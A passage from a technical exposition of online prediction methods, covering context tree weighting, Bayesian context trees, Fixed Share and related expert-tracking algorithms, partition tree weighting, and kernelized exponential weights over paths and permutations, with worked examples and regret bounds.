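|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root (no context) | 4 | 4 | 0.00107 | 9.87 |
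| Last bit was 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.273 | 1.87 |
| Last bit was 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.273 | 1.87 |

The memoryless model uses 9.87 bits, more than the 8 bits for fair coin tosses. The depth-1 tree uses 1.87 bits in each of its two contexts, or 3.74 bits in total. The root value is half of 0.00107 plus half of 0.273², or 0.0379, which gives a code length of 4.72 bits. The mixture therefore uses 0.98 bits more than the depth-1 tree because the better tree isn't known in advance. The prior weight of 1/2 on the better tree limits this loss to one bit, and the memoryless model's small contribution brings it slightly below that.

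The depth-1 tree now has posterior probability 0.986. It assigns probability 0.9 to a 0 next, and the memoryless model assigns 0.5, so the mixture assigns 0.894. If the alternation continued for 10,000 bits, the mixture would encode the sequence in about 15 bits, and the memoryless model would need about 10,007.

### Why the root value is the average over all trees

The recursion's root value is the Bayesian mixture over all the trees, computed without listing them. The prior depends on how many bits it takes to describe each tree. Starting at the root, the description has a 1 for each node that branches and a 0 for each leaf. Nodes at depth D need no bit because they must be leaves. When D = 3, the three-leaf tree from the example becomes 11000. A tree with a k-bit description gets prior weight 2^−k. Tossing a fair coin at each node above depth D to decide whether to branch produces trees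 with the same probabilities.

For a tree U that starts at node s, let q(U) be its prior weight multiplied by the KT probabilities at its leaves. The claim is that P(s) is the sum of q(U) over all such trees. The proof works upwards from the bottom:

1. At depth D the only tree is the leaf itself. Its description is empty, so its weight is 1 and the sum is KT(a_s, b_s).
2. Higher up, the tree may stop at s. The description is a single 0, so this tree contributes ½ KT(a_s, b_s).
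3. Otherwise the tree branches into some subtree U₀ at 0s and some subtree U₁ at 1s. Its description is a 1 followed by theirs, and its leaves are their leaves, so q(U) = ½ q(U₀) q(U₁). Summing over all pairs gives

$$\sum_{U_0}\sum_{U_1} \tfrac12\, q(U_0)\,q(U_1) = \tfrac12\Big(\sum_{U_0} q(U_0)\Big)\Big(\sum_{U_1} q(U_1)\Big) = \tfrac12\, P(0s)\,P(1s).$$

The saving comes entirely from the last line, which turns a sum of products into a product of sums. With D = 5, this replaces a sum of 677 × 677 = 458,329 terms with one multiplication of two numbers that the algorithm has already computed.

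The step depends on two facts. The prior factors, because the descriptions of the two subtrees simply follow one another and say nothing about each other. The likelihood also factors, because no bit of the sequence falls under both subtrees and each leaf has its own independent coin. (Sums over the paths of a graph have a similar structure.)

### Time, memory and regret

A new bit changes the counts only at the contexts that match the recent past, which are the D+1 nodes on one path from the root. The algorithm updates these nodes from the bottom up. To find the probability that the next bit is 1, it computes what the root value would become after a 1 and divides by the current root value. Running time is proportional to the length of the sequence, and memory grows no faster, because the algorithm creates a node only when the sequence first reaches it. For a million bits and D = 20, the algorithm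 makes 21 million node updates and stores at most about 2.1 million nodes.

Willems and colleagues bound the regret against every tree and every choice of its probabilities, on any sequence. For a tree with m leaves and a description of k bits, the mixture's loss over T ≥ m bits exceeds the tree's by at most

$$k + m\left(\tfrac12 \log_2 \tfrac{T}{m} + 1\right).$$

The k bits in the bound come from not knowing the tree, and the rest comes from not knowing the probabilities. Arithmetic coding, which turns forecasts into a compressed file, adds less than two bits. In the alternating example, the bound is 5 bits, and the actual regret against a source that alternates with certainty is 4.72. For the three-leaf tree and 10,000 bits, the bound is about 26 bits, or 0.003 per bit. The bound is the same for D = 20 as for D = 3, because a leaf above the maximum depth adds one bit whatever the maximum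 is. A larger D therefore takes more time and memory but does not weaken the bound for shallow trees.

The growth rate of ½ log T per unknown probability is essentially the best possible. In *Context-Tree Weighting and Bayesian Context Trees*, Kontoyiannis (2023) proves this rate as an upper bound for any finite alphabet, and uses a theorem of Jorma Rissanen to show that no other predictor can do essentially better, except on a small fraction of the possible probability values.

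### A small change that breaks the recursion

The recursion fails if two contexts in different parts of the tree, such as 01 and 10, may share one coin. If four zeros have followed each context, separate coins give the data probability 0.273² = 0.075, and a shared coin gives KT(8, 0) = 0.196. The shared value depends on the combined counts from both sides of the root, so the sum over models no longer splits into parts that can be computed separately on each side.

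Models that allow any grouping of contexts are called sparse Markov chains. They are useful because two quite different pasts can have the same consequences. But their number grows much faster than the number of trees. The 16 contexts of length four allow 10,480,142,147 groupings, compared with 677 trees of depth at most four. Kontoyiannis and colleagues write that the lack of structure makes it hard to identify good models in this class, and the algorithms they cite for finding the most probable one are approximate.

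Other changes do less harm to the recursion. A prior that depends on the number of leaves in the whole tree does not factor, but the recursion still works if each node keeps a list of sums, one for each possible number of leaves below it. For each total, a parent multiplies entries, one from each child, whose leaf counts add up to that total, then sums the products. This is slower but still takes far less computation than listing the trees.

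### Larger alphabets, unlimited depth and switching

For an alphabet of m symbols, each node has m children, and the KT forecast for a symbol becomes (its count + 1/2)/(total count + m/2). Kontoyiannis and colleagues also replace the fair coin by a stopping probability β:

$$P(s) = \beta\, KT(s) + (1-\beta)\prod_{j} P(js).$$

For an alphabet of m symbols, the recommended β is close to 1 − 2^(1−m), which is 1/2 for bits and 7/8 for the four letters of DNA. This is meant to penalize larger trees adequately even when each branching adds many leaves. Time and memory are of order nmD for n symbols and maximum tree depth D.

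Large alphabets remain difficult for CTW because there are many probabilities to learn in each context. A variant called decomposed CTW represents each symbol as a series of yes-or-no choices and runs a binary context tree for each choice. *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (Begleiter, El-Yaniv and Yona, 2004) compares six predictors on proteins, English text and music. Decomposed CTW and a compression method called prediction by partial match had the lowest log loss, but a modified Lempel–Ziv compressor was better than both at assigning proteins to families.

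The depth limit D can also be removed. Willems (1998), in *The context-tree weighting method*, showed how to do this while storing at most 2T − 1 records for a sequence of length T.

CTW assumes that one tree fits the whole sequence. In 2012 Joel Veness and colleagues relaxed this assumption with context tree switching, which replaces the fixed average at each node with an average over all schedules for switching between stopping there and looking further back. Each node keeps two running weights, and after every visit a small share of each passes to the other. Time and memory are of the same order as for CTW, although the class of models is strictly larger. Veness and colleagues reported consistently better compression than CTW on the Calgary Corpus, a standard set of test files.

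### Bayesian context trees

Compression uses only the root value, P(root), which is also the normaliser for the posterior over trees. The exact posterior probability of any tree is its prior weight times the KT probabilities at its leaves, divided by P(root). Kontoyiannis and colleagues developed this use of the recursion under the name Bayesian Context Trees. They find the most probable tree by replacing the sum in the recursion with the larger of its two terms, which works because maximising a product over independent choices also splits into separate maximisations. An extension lists the k most probable trees, but its running time rises steeply with k.

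They tested the method on 10,000 simulated symbols from the 13-leaf chain with a maximum depth of 10, which allows more than 10^5900 trees. The most probable tree was the true one, with posterior probability 0.39 compared with a prior of 5.8 × 10^−6. With only 1,000 symbols the true tree came fourth, at 0.02, and the leading tree had one level fewer. Their other data sets show how much the posterior can vary in concentration:

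| Data | Length | Maximum depth | Posterior of the most probable tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS-CoV-2 genome | 29,903 bases | 10 | 0.963 |
| Song of the wood pewee | 1,327 phrases | 10 | 0.124 |
| Spikes of one neuron in a monkey | 3,919,361 bits | 100 | 2.1 × 10^−8 |

For the genome, selecting one tree would give almost the same forecasts as averaging over all of them. For the neuron, no single tree has appreciable probability, but in all 50 of the most probable trees, the chance of a spike depends mainly on the time since the last spike.

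They also compared the exact average's forecasts with those of four other methods on 1,000 simulated symbols. When the methods trained on the first 100 symbols and predicted the other 900, the exact average had about 3.7 percent lower log loss than the next best method. Part of that advantage comes from the design of the comparison, because the average continued to learn during the test while the other methods kept the model they had chosen in training.

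Exact node values can also help with sampling from the posterior. Kontoyiannis and colleagues simulated a chain of 1,850 symbols in which each depends only on the one three steps earlier. The two most probable trees were the root alone, with probability 0.35, and a complicated tree of depth three, with probability 0.24. A random walk that adds or removes one set of leaves at a time never moved between the two in a million steps, because every route passes through a tree with probability 3 × 10^−19. Adding direct jumps between the most probable trees solved the problem. Kontoyiannis also mentions a simpler sampler that needs no random walk. It starts at the root and stops at each node with probability equal to the first term's share of P(s). In the alternating example, this probability is 0.014 at the root. Each run gives an independent draw from the exact posterior.

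### Priors that put weights on nodes

A stopping probability is an indirect way of expressing beliefs about trees. An analyst may think that the memory is about three days long, or that it never reaches past the last full stop in a text. Paulichen and Freguglia (2026), in *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors*, let the analyst give each context s a weight w(s) and score a tree by the product of the weights of its leaves. A recursion of the same kind adds up the scores of all trees:

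$$\Sigma(s) = w(s) + \prod_j \Sigma(js), \qquad \Sigma(s) = w(s)\ \text{at the maximum depth}.$$

Running the recursion with every weight w(s) set to 1 counts the trees. For any choice of weights, running it once with w(s) and once with w(s) multiplied by KT(s), then dividing the second root value by the first, gives the exact probability of the data under the weighted mixture of trees. For binary data, weights of 1/4 at nodes shallower than the maximum depth and 1/2 at nodes of maximum depth reproduce CTW.

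The new family contains no new distributions. Paulichen and Freguglia prove that every choice of node weights is equivalent to some choice of a separate branching probability at each node, and Nakahara and colleagues had already made such priors tractable in 2022. The new family does make beliefs easier to state. For example, giving weight zero to every context that extends past the last occurrence of a chosen symbol limits the memory to what has happened since then. Priors that score whole trees without factoring over the leaves still need random-walk sampling.

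In one simulation the data came from a source whose memory did end at the last 0. With the matching prior, the most probable tree was correct for 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 symbols. With the CTW prior it was correct only for the last two. There was only one simulated sequence of each length, so the comparison is an illustration more than a measurement. (The paper puts the number of binary trees of depth ten at 1.44 × 10^217, but its own recurrence gives an exponent of 181.)

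Paulichen and Freguglia also applied several priors to daily changes in the S&P 500 from 1990 to 2025, classed as down, neutral or up. A prior favouring contexts of length three made the data about 74,000 times as probable as the CTW prior did. That ratio is large as evidence between the two priors, but the gain in forecasting is only 16 bits over some 9,000 trading days, or less than 0.002 bits a day.

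The uniform prior did far worse than the CTW prior, with a probability 180 orders of magnitude lower. It gives all trees equal weight, and nearly all trees are large. With three symbols, a uniformly chosen tree that reaches a node one level above the maximum depth branches there with probability 1/2. This probability is 8/9 two levels above the maximum depth and 729/730 three levels above. The uniform prior therefore concentrates on trees with tens of thousands of leaves, each with its own probabilities to learn.

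### Prunings of a decision tree

The recursion also works on trees whose branches don't represent past symbols, such as decision trees. A decision tree sends each input from the root to a leaf by applying a test at each internal node, and a pruning replaces some of these nodes, and everything below them, with leaves. Decision-tree learners usually grow a large tree and then select one pruning to avoid fitting noise. Helmbold and Schapire (1997), in *Predicting Nearly as Well as the Best Pruning of a Decision Tree*, instead average over all prunings, treating each as an expert. Doing this directly would be infeasible, so they generalise the method of Willems and colleagues and an earlier one by Wray Buntine to compute the average efficiently.

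The factorisation carries over because each input reaches exactly one leaf of a pruning. A pruning's total loss is therefore the sum of its leaves' losses, and its exponential weight exp(−η × loss) is a product over leaves, like a likelihood. The sum over all prunings below a node u satisfies the same recursion as before, with the KT probability replaced by W(u) = exp(−η × the loss that u's own prediction would have had on the inputs that reached u). The learner can compute the averaged prediction along the input's path alone. At each node, it mixes the node's own prediction with the average from the next child on the path, in proportion to the two terms of the recursion. The sibling subtree makes no prediction for this input and affects only the mixing proportions.

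For losses between 0 and 1, the prior matters as much as it did for the S&P 500. A pruning with m leaves can be described in at most 2m − 1 bits, so exponential weights with a suitable learning rate has a total loss over T rounds at most √(T(2m − 1) ln 2 / 2) higher than that pruning's. Over 10,000 rounds, this is at most about 257 more mistakes than the best pruning with ten leaves. With a uniform prior over the 1.4 × 10^181 prunings of a full tree of depth ten, the bound would be 1,444.

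Takimoto, Maruoka and Vovk (2001), in *Predicting nearly as well as the best pruning of a decision tree*, give two more algorithms for the same task. One works for a wide class of loss functions and builds on the dynamic programming method that finds the best pruning when all the data are available in advance.

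## Tracking the best expert when it changes over time

So far the learner has competed with a single hypothesis that stays fixed for the whole sequence. But a forecaster that does well in a boom may do badly in a recession. A harder benchmark is the best sequence of experts, where the expert may change from time to time.

Suppose there are N = 10 experts and T = 1,000 rounds, and the comparison sequences switch experts exactly five times. There are 8.2 × 10^12 ways to place the switches in the 999 gaps between rounds, ten choices for the first expert and nine at each switch, which makes about 4.8 × 10^18 sequences. A uniform mixture over them has a log-loss regret of at most ln(4.8 × 10^18), or about 43 nats (natural-log units). That is only 0.043 nats per round, but the plain algorithm would need a weight for every sequence.

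### Fixed Share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, achieve nearly the same guarantee with one weight per expert. Under log loss their algorithm, Fixed Share, is an exact Bayesian mixture, and its prior generates the sequences at random. The first expert is equally likely to be any of the N. Before each later round, the sequence keeps its current expert with probability 1 − α and otherwise moves to one of the others, all equally likely. A sequence with k switches therefore has prior weight

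$$\pi = \frac1N\left(\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\right)^{k}(1-\alpha)^{T-1-k}.$$

Let $F_t(i)$ be the sum, over all sequences that have expert i in round t, of prior weight times likelihood so far. The normaliser $Z_t$ is the sum of $F_t(i)$ over the N experts. If expert i gives the next observation probability $p_{t+1}(i)$, then

$$F_{t+1}(i) = p_{t+1}(i)\left[(1-\alpha)F_t(i) + \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\big(Z_t - F_t(i)\big)\right].$$

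The bracket adds up the two ways of arriving at expert i, which are staying there and switching from another expert. The prior's next move depends only on the current expert, so one number can stand for all the sequences that end with the same expert. Dividing by the normaliser turns the recursion into an update of N weights that sum to one:

1. Multiply each weight by the probability that its expert gave to the observation, and rescale the results to sum to one. Call them $v_i$.
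2. Set the new weight of expert i to $(1-\alpha)v_i + \frac{\alpha}{N-1}(1-v_i)$.

This recursion is the forward algorithm for a hidden Markov model, where a hidden state changes at random and determines the distribution of each observation. Here the state is the identity of the current expert. With N states, the forward algorithm normally takes N² operations per round, because any state can lead to any other. Fixed Share needs only about N, because every switch has the same probability and a single total, $Z_t$, accounts for all of them. The example takes 10,000 weight updates.

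As before, the regret against a sequence is at most −ln π, which is smallest at α = k/(T − 1), here 0.005. The bound is then 44.8 nats, made up of 2.3 for the first expert, 11.0 for the later choices of expert, 26.5 for the five switches and 5.0 for the rounds without a switch. This is 1.7 nats more than the uniform mixture's bound because the Markov prior gives sequences with exactly five switches a total probability of only 0.176, and −ln 0.176 is 1.7.

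The second step of the update prevents any weight from falling too low. Suppose one expert gives every outcome probability 0.9 and another gives it 0.1 for 100 rounds, and then they swap. Under the ordinary Bayesian mixture, the second expert needs another 100 rounds to regain equal weight. Under Fixed Share with α = 0.005, its weight never falls below about 0.0005, so it overtakes the first expert after four rounds.

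### Other losses

For losses between 0 and 1, Fixed Share uses exp(−η × loss) in place of the probability, which gives exponential weights over all the sequences. Hedge's analysis then applies with 44.8 in place of ln N, so the regret in the example is at most √(1,000 × 44.8/2), or about 150. The bound against a single fixed expert would be about 34. For k switches, *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives the order of growth as √(Tk log(NT)) for bounded losses and k log(NT) for mixable ones. Herbster and Warmuth also have a variant whose extra loss depends on the loss of the best sequence instead of on T when the loss per round is at most one.

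*Derandomizing Stochastic Prediction Strategies* (Vovk, 1999) gives a more general account. It treats the whole pool of experts as one random predictor that draws an expert from the prior and copies its predictions. If this predictor has probability at least p of finishing with loss at most L, the learner can keep its own loss to at most cL + a ln(1/p), where c and a depend on the loss function and both equal 1 for log loss. In tracking, the random predictor switches experts according to the Markov prior. Fixed Share is then an instance of Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm that treats each sequence of experts as a single expert.

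Vovk's bound can be much smaller than −ln π because p includes every sequence that does well. If each of the five switches could occur anywhere in a stretch of 20 rounds without adding to the loss, p would be 20^5 times larger and the bound would drop by 15 nats, to about 30.

### Priors that need only a few states

Koolen and de Rooij (2008), in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, generalize this construction. They write a prior over sequences of experts as a hidden Markov model in which each state specifies which expert to follow. Only the choice of expert has to follow the model, so the experts can use all the past data and can even be learning algorithms themselves. The forward algorithm computes the exact mixture in time proportional to the number of possible transitions, which depends on what each state has to record.

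| Prior on sequences | What the state records | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| One expert throughout | the expert | TN |
| Fixed Share | the expert | TN |
| Switch distribution | the expert, and whether another switch is possible | TN |
| Universal share (unknown switching rate) | the expert, and the number of switches so far | T²N |
| Run-length model | the expert, and when the last switch occurred | T²N |
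| Fresh random expert each round, unknown frequencies | how often each expert has been used | T² for two experts |

With known frequencies, the last prior needs no memory and takes N operations per round. When the frequencies are unknown, the state must include a count for every expert, and after 1,000 rounds ten experts have 2.9 × 10^21 possible sets of counts. Under log loss, the mixture with unknown frequencies is a form of Cover's universal portfolio, with experts as assets and the probabilities they assign as daily returns. Sampling and VB-FTRL are therefore possible substitutes for the exact sum.

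### Unknown switching rates

Fixed Share needs the switching rate in advance. In the example, a rate ten times too low raises the bound by 7 nats, and a rate ten times too high raises it by 34. Universal share, which Paul Volf and Frans Willems introduced, averages over all rates with the same prior that the KT estimator uses for a coin's bias. Bousquet shows in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* that the additional loss equals the loss of estimating a coin's bias. This is at most 1 + ½ log₂ T bits, or 4.1 nats in the example, but the running time becomes quadratic in T.

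The learner can reduce computation by running one copy of Fixed Share for each rate in a finite grid and combining the copies with an ordinary Bayesian mixture. Claire Monteleoni and Tommi Jaakkola used about √T well-chosen rates, which preserves the guarantee up to a constant but requires knowing T in advance. A much coarser grid is enough when switches are rare. With the ten rates 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/1,024, the bound in the example is 47.2 nats, compared with 48.9 for universal share. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) also uses a grid, running Hedge over copies of Fixed Share to decide when to follow a forecast, reverse it or play safe.

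De Rooij, Van Erven and Grünwald introduced the switch distribution, and Koolen and de Rooij recast it as a hidden Markov model. It requires no tuning and takes about as long to run as Fixed Share. Its probability of switching after t rounds is 1/(t + 1), and at each switch there is a fixed chance that the new expert stays for good. Its bound is at most 59 nats in the example, so it can be clearly weaker than the bound for a tuned Fixed Share. But it depends on when the last switch occurs and not on T. If all five switches come in the first 100 rounds, the bound is 45 nats however long the sequence continues, whereas the bound for Fixed Share with the best rate is 79 nats over a million rounds.

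### Returning to a small pool of experts

Fixed Share treats a return to an expert that did well earlier the same as a switch to any other expert. Suppose the comparison sequence switches 100 times in 10,000 rounds but uses only five of a million experts. Fixed Share needs ln(10^6), or 13.8 nats, to specify the expert at each switch. Naming the five experts first would take 64 nats, and each switch would then need only ln 4, or 1.4 nats.

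Yoav Freund asked how to do this efficiently. Running Fixed Share on every possible pool would come close to the ideal, but would take 4 × 10^28 weights. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, instead change the sharing step of Fixed Share so that it redistributes the shared weight in proportion to the experts' weights in earlier rounds. An expert that once did well therefore keeps a higher weight than one that never did. The simpler of their two versions averages all past weight vectors equally, and the other favours recent ones.

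Bousquet and Warmuth prove that, given all the data, it is NP-complete to decide whether some sequence with k switches that uses at most m experts from the full set has zero loss. The proof reduces three-dimensional matching, where the task is to choose non-overlapping triples that cover a set of items, to this problem. Each item becomes a round and each triple becomes an expert that is right only in its own three rounds, so a small enough pool with zero loss is exactly a matching. Without a limit on the pool, dynamic programming finds the best sequence with at most k switches in time TNk, as *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) describes. An online learner can still have low regret despite the hardness result, because it never has to find the best sequence.

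Each weight vector their method stores is itself a mixture of earlier ones, so, as *Freezing and Sleeping* (2010) points out, the vectors are not Bayesian posteriors. In *Putting Bayes to sleep*, Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth found a Bayesian interpretation using specialists, which are experts that are awake only in some rounds. A sleeping specialist copies the learner's own forecast, so its weight does not change. A comparison sequence that uses five experts corresponds to five specialists, with exactly one awake in each round.

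A specialist's final weight is its prior weight times the ratio of its likelihood to the learner's over its waking rounds, and this weight cannot exceed 1. The waking rounds of the five specialists together cover every round exactly once, so multiplying the five inequalities bounds the learner's regret by the sum of −ln(prior weight) over the five specialists.

If each specialist switches between awake and asleep according to a two-state Markov chain, the learner needs only two weights per expert, one for each state. The asleep weight does not fall while the expert does badly, which provides the long-term memory. The table gives the bounds for the example, with parameters tuned to it.

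| Method | Regret bound, in nats | Weights stored |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed Share | 1,955 | N |
| Mixing past posteriors, equal average | 1,550 | 2N |
| Mixing past posteriors, favouring recent ones | 1,461 | NT, or about N log T by approximation |
| Specialists with Markov sleep | 1,331 | 2N |
| Fixed Share on every pool | 765 | 4 × 10^28 |

Much of the gap between the last two rows comes from the switch times. Each switch appears in two specialists' schedules, once when one falls asleep and once when another wakes, so the bound counts it twice. The advantage over Fixed Share also requires many experts, because with only ten, choosing a new expert adds little to Fixed Share's bound.

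Bousquet and Warmuth tested the methods on artificial data with 20,000 experts. When the best expert rotated through a pool of ten, plain Fixed Share had slightly lower loss on the first cycle, when each of the ten was new, and mixing past posteriors did clearly better afterwards. The two ways of averaging past posteriors performed about equally well, despite their different bounds. Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, credit Robinson and Herbster's *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) with reducing the computational cost of these methods to order N per round.

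### A continuous pool

Assos and colleagues show that this success does not carry over to continuous classes. Their experts are the points of a d-dimensional ball, and the losses are exp-concave, so the mixture argument works if the learner plays the weighted average of the points. Replacing the ball with a fine grid makes the class finite, and mixing past posteriors then has regret of order md + k, up to logarithmic factors, for k switches among m points. But the number of grid points is exponential in d. The known polynomial-time methods start learning again after every switch, and their regret is of order dk.

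The gap cannot close completely if a conjecture about planted cliques is true. In a random hypergraph, each group of r vertices is joined with probability 1/2. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time test can tell whether someone has hidden a small set of vertices with all its groups joined in such a hypergraph. Assos and colleagues turn the hypergraph into a sequence of losses. If there is a hidden set, a comparator that switches between just two points does much better than one that always stays at the centre of the ball, and so must a learner with low regret. If there is none, the losses depend on random signs and no learner is likely to gain much. The gain of a polynomial-time learner with low regret would therefore reveal whether there is a hidden set, which the conjecture rules out.

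Polynomial-time methods therefore have regret of order at least k√d in the worst case, up to lower-order factors in the exponent. For d = 100, k = 1,000 and m = 2, ignoring constants, the grid's regret is about 1,200, the conditional lower bound is 10,000 and the best known fast method's regret is 100,000. When the losses are strongly convex (they curve upwards in every direction), relearning adds little regret and there is no such gap.

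### Partition tree weighting

Sometimes there is no list of experts, only one model whose parameters change at unknown times. The natural comparison is then with a copy of the model that restarts at each change. An exact average over all ways of dividing T rounds into segments takes on the order of T² steps, because every possible starting time needs its own copy of the model. Veness, White and colleagues (2012), in *Partition Tree Weighting*, restrict the divisions to those that come from repeatedly cutting a segment exactly in half. For T = 2^d rounds and a base model ρ, the average satisfies the same kind of recursion as CTW:

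$$\mathrm{PTW}_d(x_{1:T}) = \tfrac12\,\rho(x_{1:T}) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{PTW}_{d-1}(x_{1:T/2})\;\mathrm{PTW}_{d-1}(x_{T/2+1:T}).$$

Only one segment at each scale contains the current round, and a finished segment needs only one stored number. A million rounds require 21 running copies of the model instead of up to a million. For T rounds, the method takes on the order of T log T steps in total and stores about log T numbers besides the models.

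The restriction reduces accuracy when matching a change requires many segments. In 1,024 rounds, a single change after round 512 takes 3 bits to describe. A change after round 513 takes 19 bits, and the second regime breaks into nine segments, each of which has to learn its statistics again. In general, matching a division of T rounds into s segments may take s(⌈log₂ T⌉ + 1) segments and twice that many bits of description, in addition to the bits lost to learning within each segment. For a coin whose bias changes five times in 1,000 tosses, the method is guaranteed to come within about 330 bits of the best piecewise model, whereas naming the change points directly and learning six biases would take about 71. Veness and colleagues nevertheless report better results than competing fast methods in all their experiments.

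*Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2025) applies the method to a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees only that action's outcome, while the actions' success rates may change abruptly. Computing the average over all binary divisions of up to 2^D rounds takes time proportional to D per round and memory proportional to D times the number of actions.

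## Paths, subsets and permutations: experts built from shared parts

Fixed Share averages over sequences of experts. Each sequence is a path through a grid with a column for each round and a row for each expert. The forward algorithm sums the weights of all the paths quickly because each path's weight is a product with one factor per step. The same arithmetic works for other classes whose members are built from a small set of shared components. A route consists of road segments, a committee of people, and a timetable of pairings between planes and flights. We assume that each component has a loss between 0 and 1 in every round and that an expert's loss is the sum of its components' losses.

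### One weight per edge

In a grid of 20 by 20 vertices where each move goes right or down, 35,345,263,800 paths lead from the top left corner to the bottom right. Each path uses 38 of the grid's 760 edges. A path's past loss is a sum over its edges, so its exponential weight is a product over them, just as a pruning's weight was a product over its leaves. Let $b_{uv} = e^{-\eta L_{uv}}$, where $L_{uv}$ is the total past loss of the edge from u to v. The 760 numbers $b_{uv}$ then determine all 35 billion path weights.

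Takimoto and Warmuth (2003), in *Path Kernels and Multiplicative Updates*, use this structure to run multiplicative updates over all paths. Each round takes three steps:

1. Compute a value V(u) for every vertex, working backwards from the destination, whose value is 1. The value of any other vertex is $V(u) = \sum_v b_{uv} V(v)$, which is the total weight of all paths from u to the destination. The value of the starting vertex, divided by the number of paths, is the normaliser.
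2. Draw a path by walking forwards from the start. At vertex u, move to v with probability $b_{uv}V(v)/V(u)$. Along a complete path the V terms cancel except the first, so the path's probability is its weight divided by the total.
3. Observe the edge losses, and multiply each $b_{uv}$ by exp(−η × the loss of that edge).

A graph with five edges shows the steps. It has a start s, a destination t and two vertices a and b between them. Let η = ln 2, so that each unit of loss halves a weight.

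| Edge | Past loss | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| s to a | 1 | 1/2 |
| s to b | 2 | 1/4 |
| a to b | 0 | 1 |
| a to t | 2 | 1/4 |
| b to t | 1 | 1/2 |

Working backwards, V(b) = 1/2, V(a) = 1 × 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and V(s) = 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/2. The walk goes from s to a with probability (3/8)/(1/2) = 3/4, and from a to b with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, so it takes the path s, a, b, t with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. Listing the paths gives the same answer, since s, a, b, t has weight 1/4 and the other two paths, s, a, t and s, b, t, have weight 1/8 each. If the edge from a to b then incurs a loss of 1, its factor drops to 1/2 and V(a) drops to 1/2. The probability of going from s to a falls from 3/4 to 2/3, although neither edge out of s has incurred a loss.

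On the grid, 10,000 rounds take about 15 million edge operations. Keeping one weight per path would require 3.5 × 10^14 updates, which would take four days at a billion updates per second. A path can lose at most 38 in a round, so the usual regret bound is multiplied by 38. This gives about 13,200 in total, or 1.3 per round.

The backward sum requires a graph without directed cycles, so that each vertex can be processed after all the vertices it leads to. If the graph has cycles and a path may not visit a vertex twice, even counting the paths is #P-hard. A path's loss must also be the sum of the losses on its edges. Winnow over monomials has no such shortcut because it changes a monomial's weight only when all the monomial's variables are present, and this update does not split into one factor per variable.

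### The kernel condition

Paths are one case of a general method. Farina, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games*, consider any class of objects built from d components and define the kernel

$$K(x,y) = \sum_{\text{objects}} \;\prod_{k \,\in\, \text{object}} x_k\, y_k .$$

If x holds the factors $b_k$ and y is all ones, the kernel is the total weight. Setting the entry of y for one component to 0 removes every object that contains this component. The probability that exponential weights uses component k is therefore

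$$1 - \frac{K(b, \bar e_k)}{K(b, \mathbf 1)},$$

where $\bar e_k$ is all ones except for a 0 in place k. In the five-edge graph, removing the edge from a to b leaves a weight of 1/4 out of 1/2, so the edge's usage is 1/2, as before. With d + 1 kernel evaluations per round, the learner knows the usage of every component, and these usages determine its expected loss.

The method is fast only if there is a fast way to evaluate the kernel for the class with arbitrary weights on the components. Being able to count the objects is not enough, as in the case of permutations.

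| Class | Example | Number of objects | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths without cycles | 20-by-20 grid | 3.5 × 10^10 | backward sum over 760 edges |
| Subsets of fixed size | 10 items out of 100 | 1.7 × 10^13 | table with about 1,000 entries |
| Spanning trees | 20 vertices, all linked | 2.6 × 10^23 | one 19-by-19 determinant |
| Plans in a game | 100 signals, 3 actions each | 5.2 × 10^47 | product of 100 short sums |
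| Permutations | 20 items | 2.4 × 10^18 | permanent, #P-hard |

Let R(n, k) be the total weight of the k-element subsets of the first n items. Each subset either omits item n or includes it, so $R(n,k) = R(n-1,k) + b_n R(n-1,k-1)$. A spanning tree is a set of edges that links all the vertices of a graph without forming a loop, and Kirchhoff's theorem gives the total weight of all spanning trees as a determinant.

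Farina and colleagues mainly targeted games with hidden information. A plan in such a game fixes an action for every situation the player might face. If the player sees one of 100 signals and then picks one of three actions, there are 3^100 plans but only 300 signal-action pairs. The sum over plans is then a product of 100 sums with three terms each. When further decisions follow, the calculation alternates between sums over actions and products over the situations that may come next, much as context tree weighting does. The kernel method exactly runs exponential weights over whole plans, which game theorists had regarded as impractical, and its time per round is proportional to the number of situation-action pairs.

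Since the method produces the same strategies as exponential weights, theorems about exponential weights also apply to it. Its regret bound for T rounds grows with the square root of the number of actions in a plan, while the best earlier bound for equally fast methods grew in proportion to that number. In the example, the new bound is smaller by a factor of about ten. An "optimistic" variant uses the last loss as its prediction of the next one. If every player uses this variant, each player's regret grows only like a power of log T. In two-player zero-sum games with suitable learning rates, the strategies themselves, not just their averages over time, converge to an equilibrium. However, Farina and colleagues report that counterfactual regret minimisation, an older method with a weaker guarantee, performs best in practice in most games.

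### Permutations and the permanent

*Learning Permutations with Exponential Weights* (Helmbold and Warmuth, 2009) describes an airline that must assign n planes of different sizes to n routes each day before it knows the demand. Each assignment is a permutation, and its loss is the sum of n entries, one from each row and column of a table whose entry (i, j) is the loss of putting plane i on route j. Many losses for rankings also have this form, such as the total distance of the items from their correct positions. The number of pairs of items in the wrong order does not, because whether a pair is in the wrong order depends on the positions of both items.

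Let $F_{ij}$ be exp(−η × the past loss of putting plane i on route j). The weight of a permutation is the product of its n entries of F, and the sum over all permutations is the permanent of F. A determinant adds up the same products, but half of them carry a minus sign. Those signs let row operations simplify a matrix without changing its determinant, which doesn't work for the permanent. Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent exactly is #P-hard even for matrices of zeros and ones. Ryser's formula needs about n2^n steps, which is 21 million for 20 planes but 5.6 × 10^16 for 50. Farina and colleagues list permutations among the classes with an efficient kernel, but the kernel for permutations is the permanent, so Valiant's hardness result applies to it.

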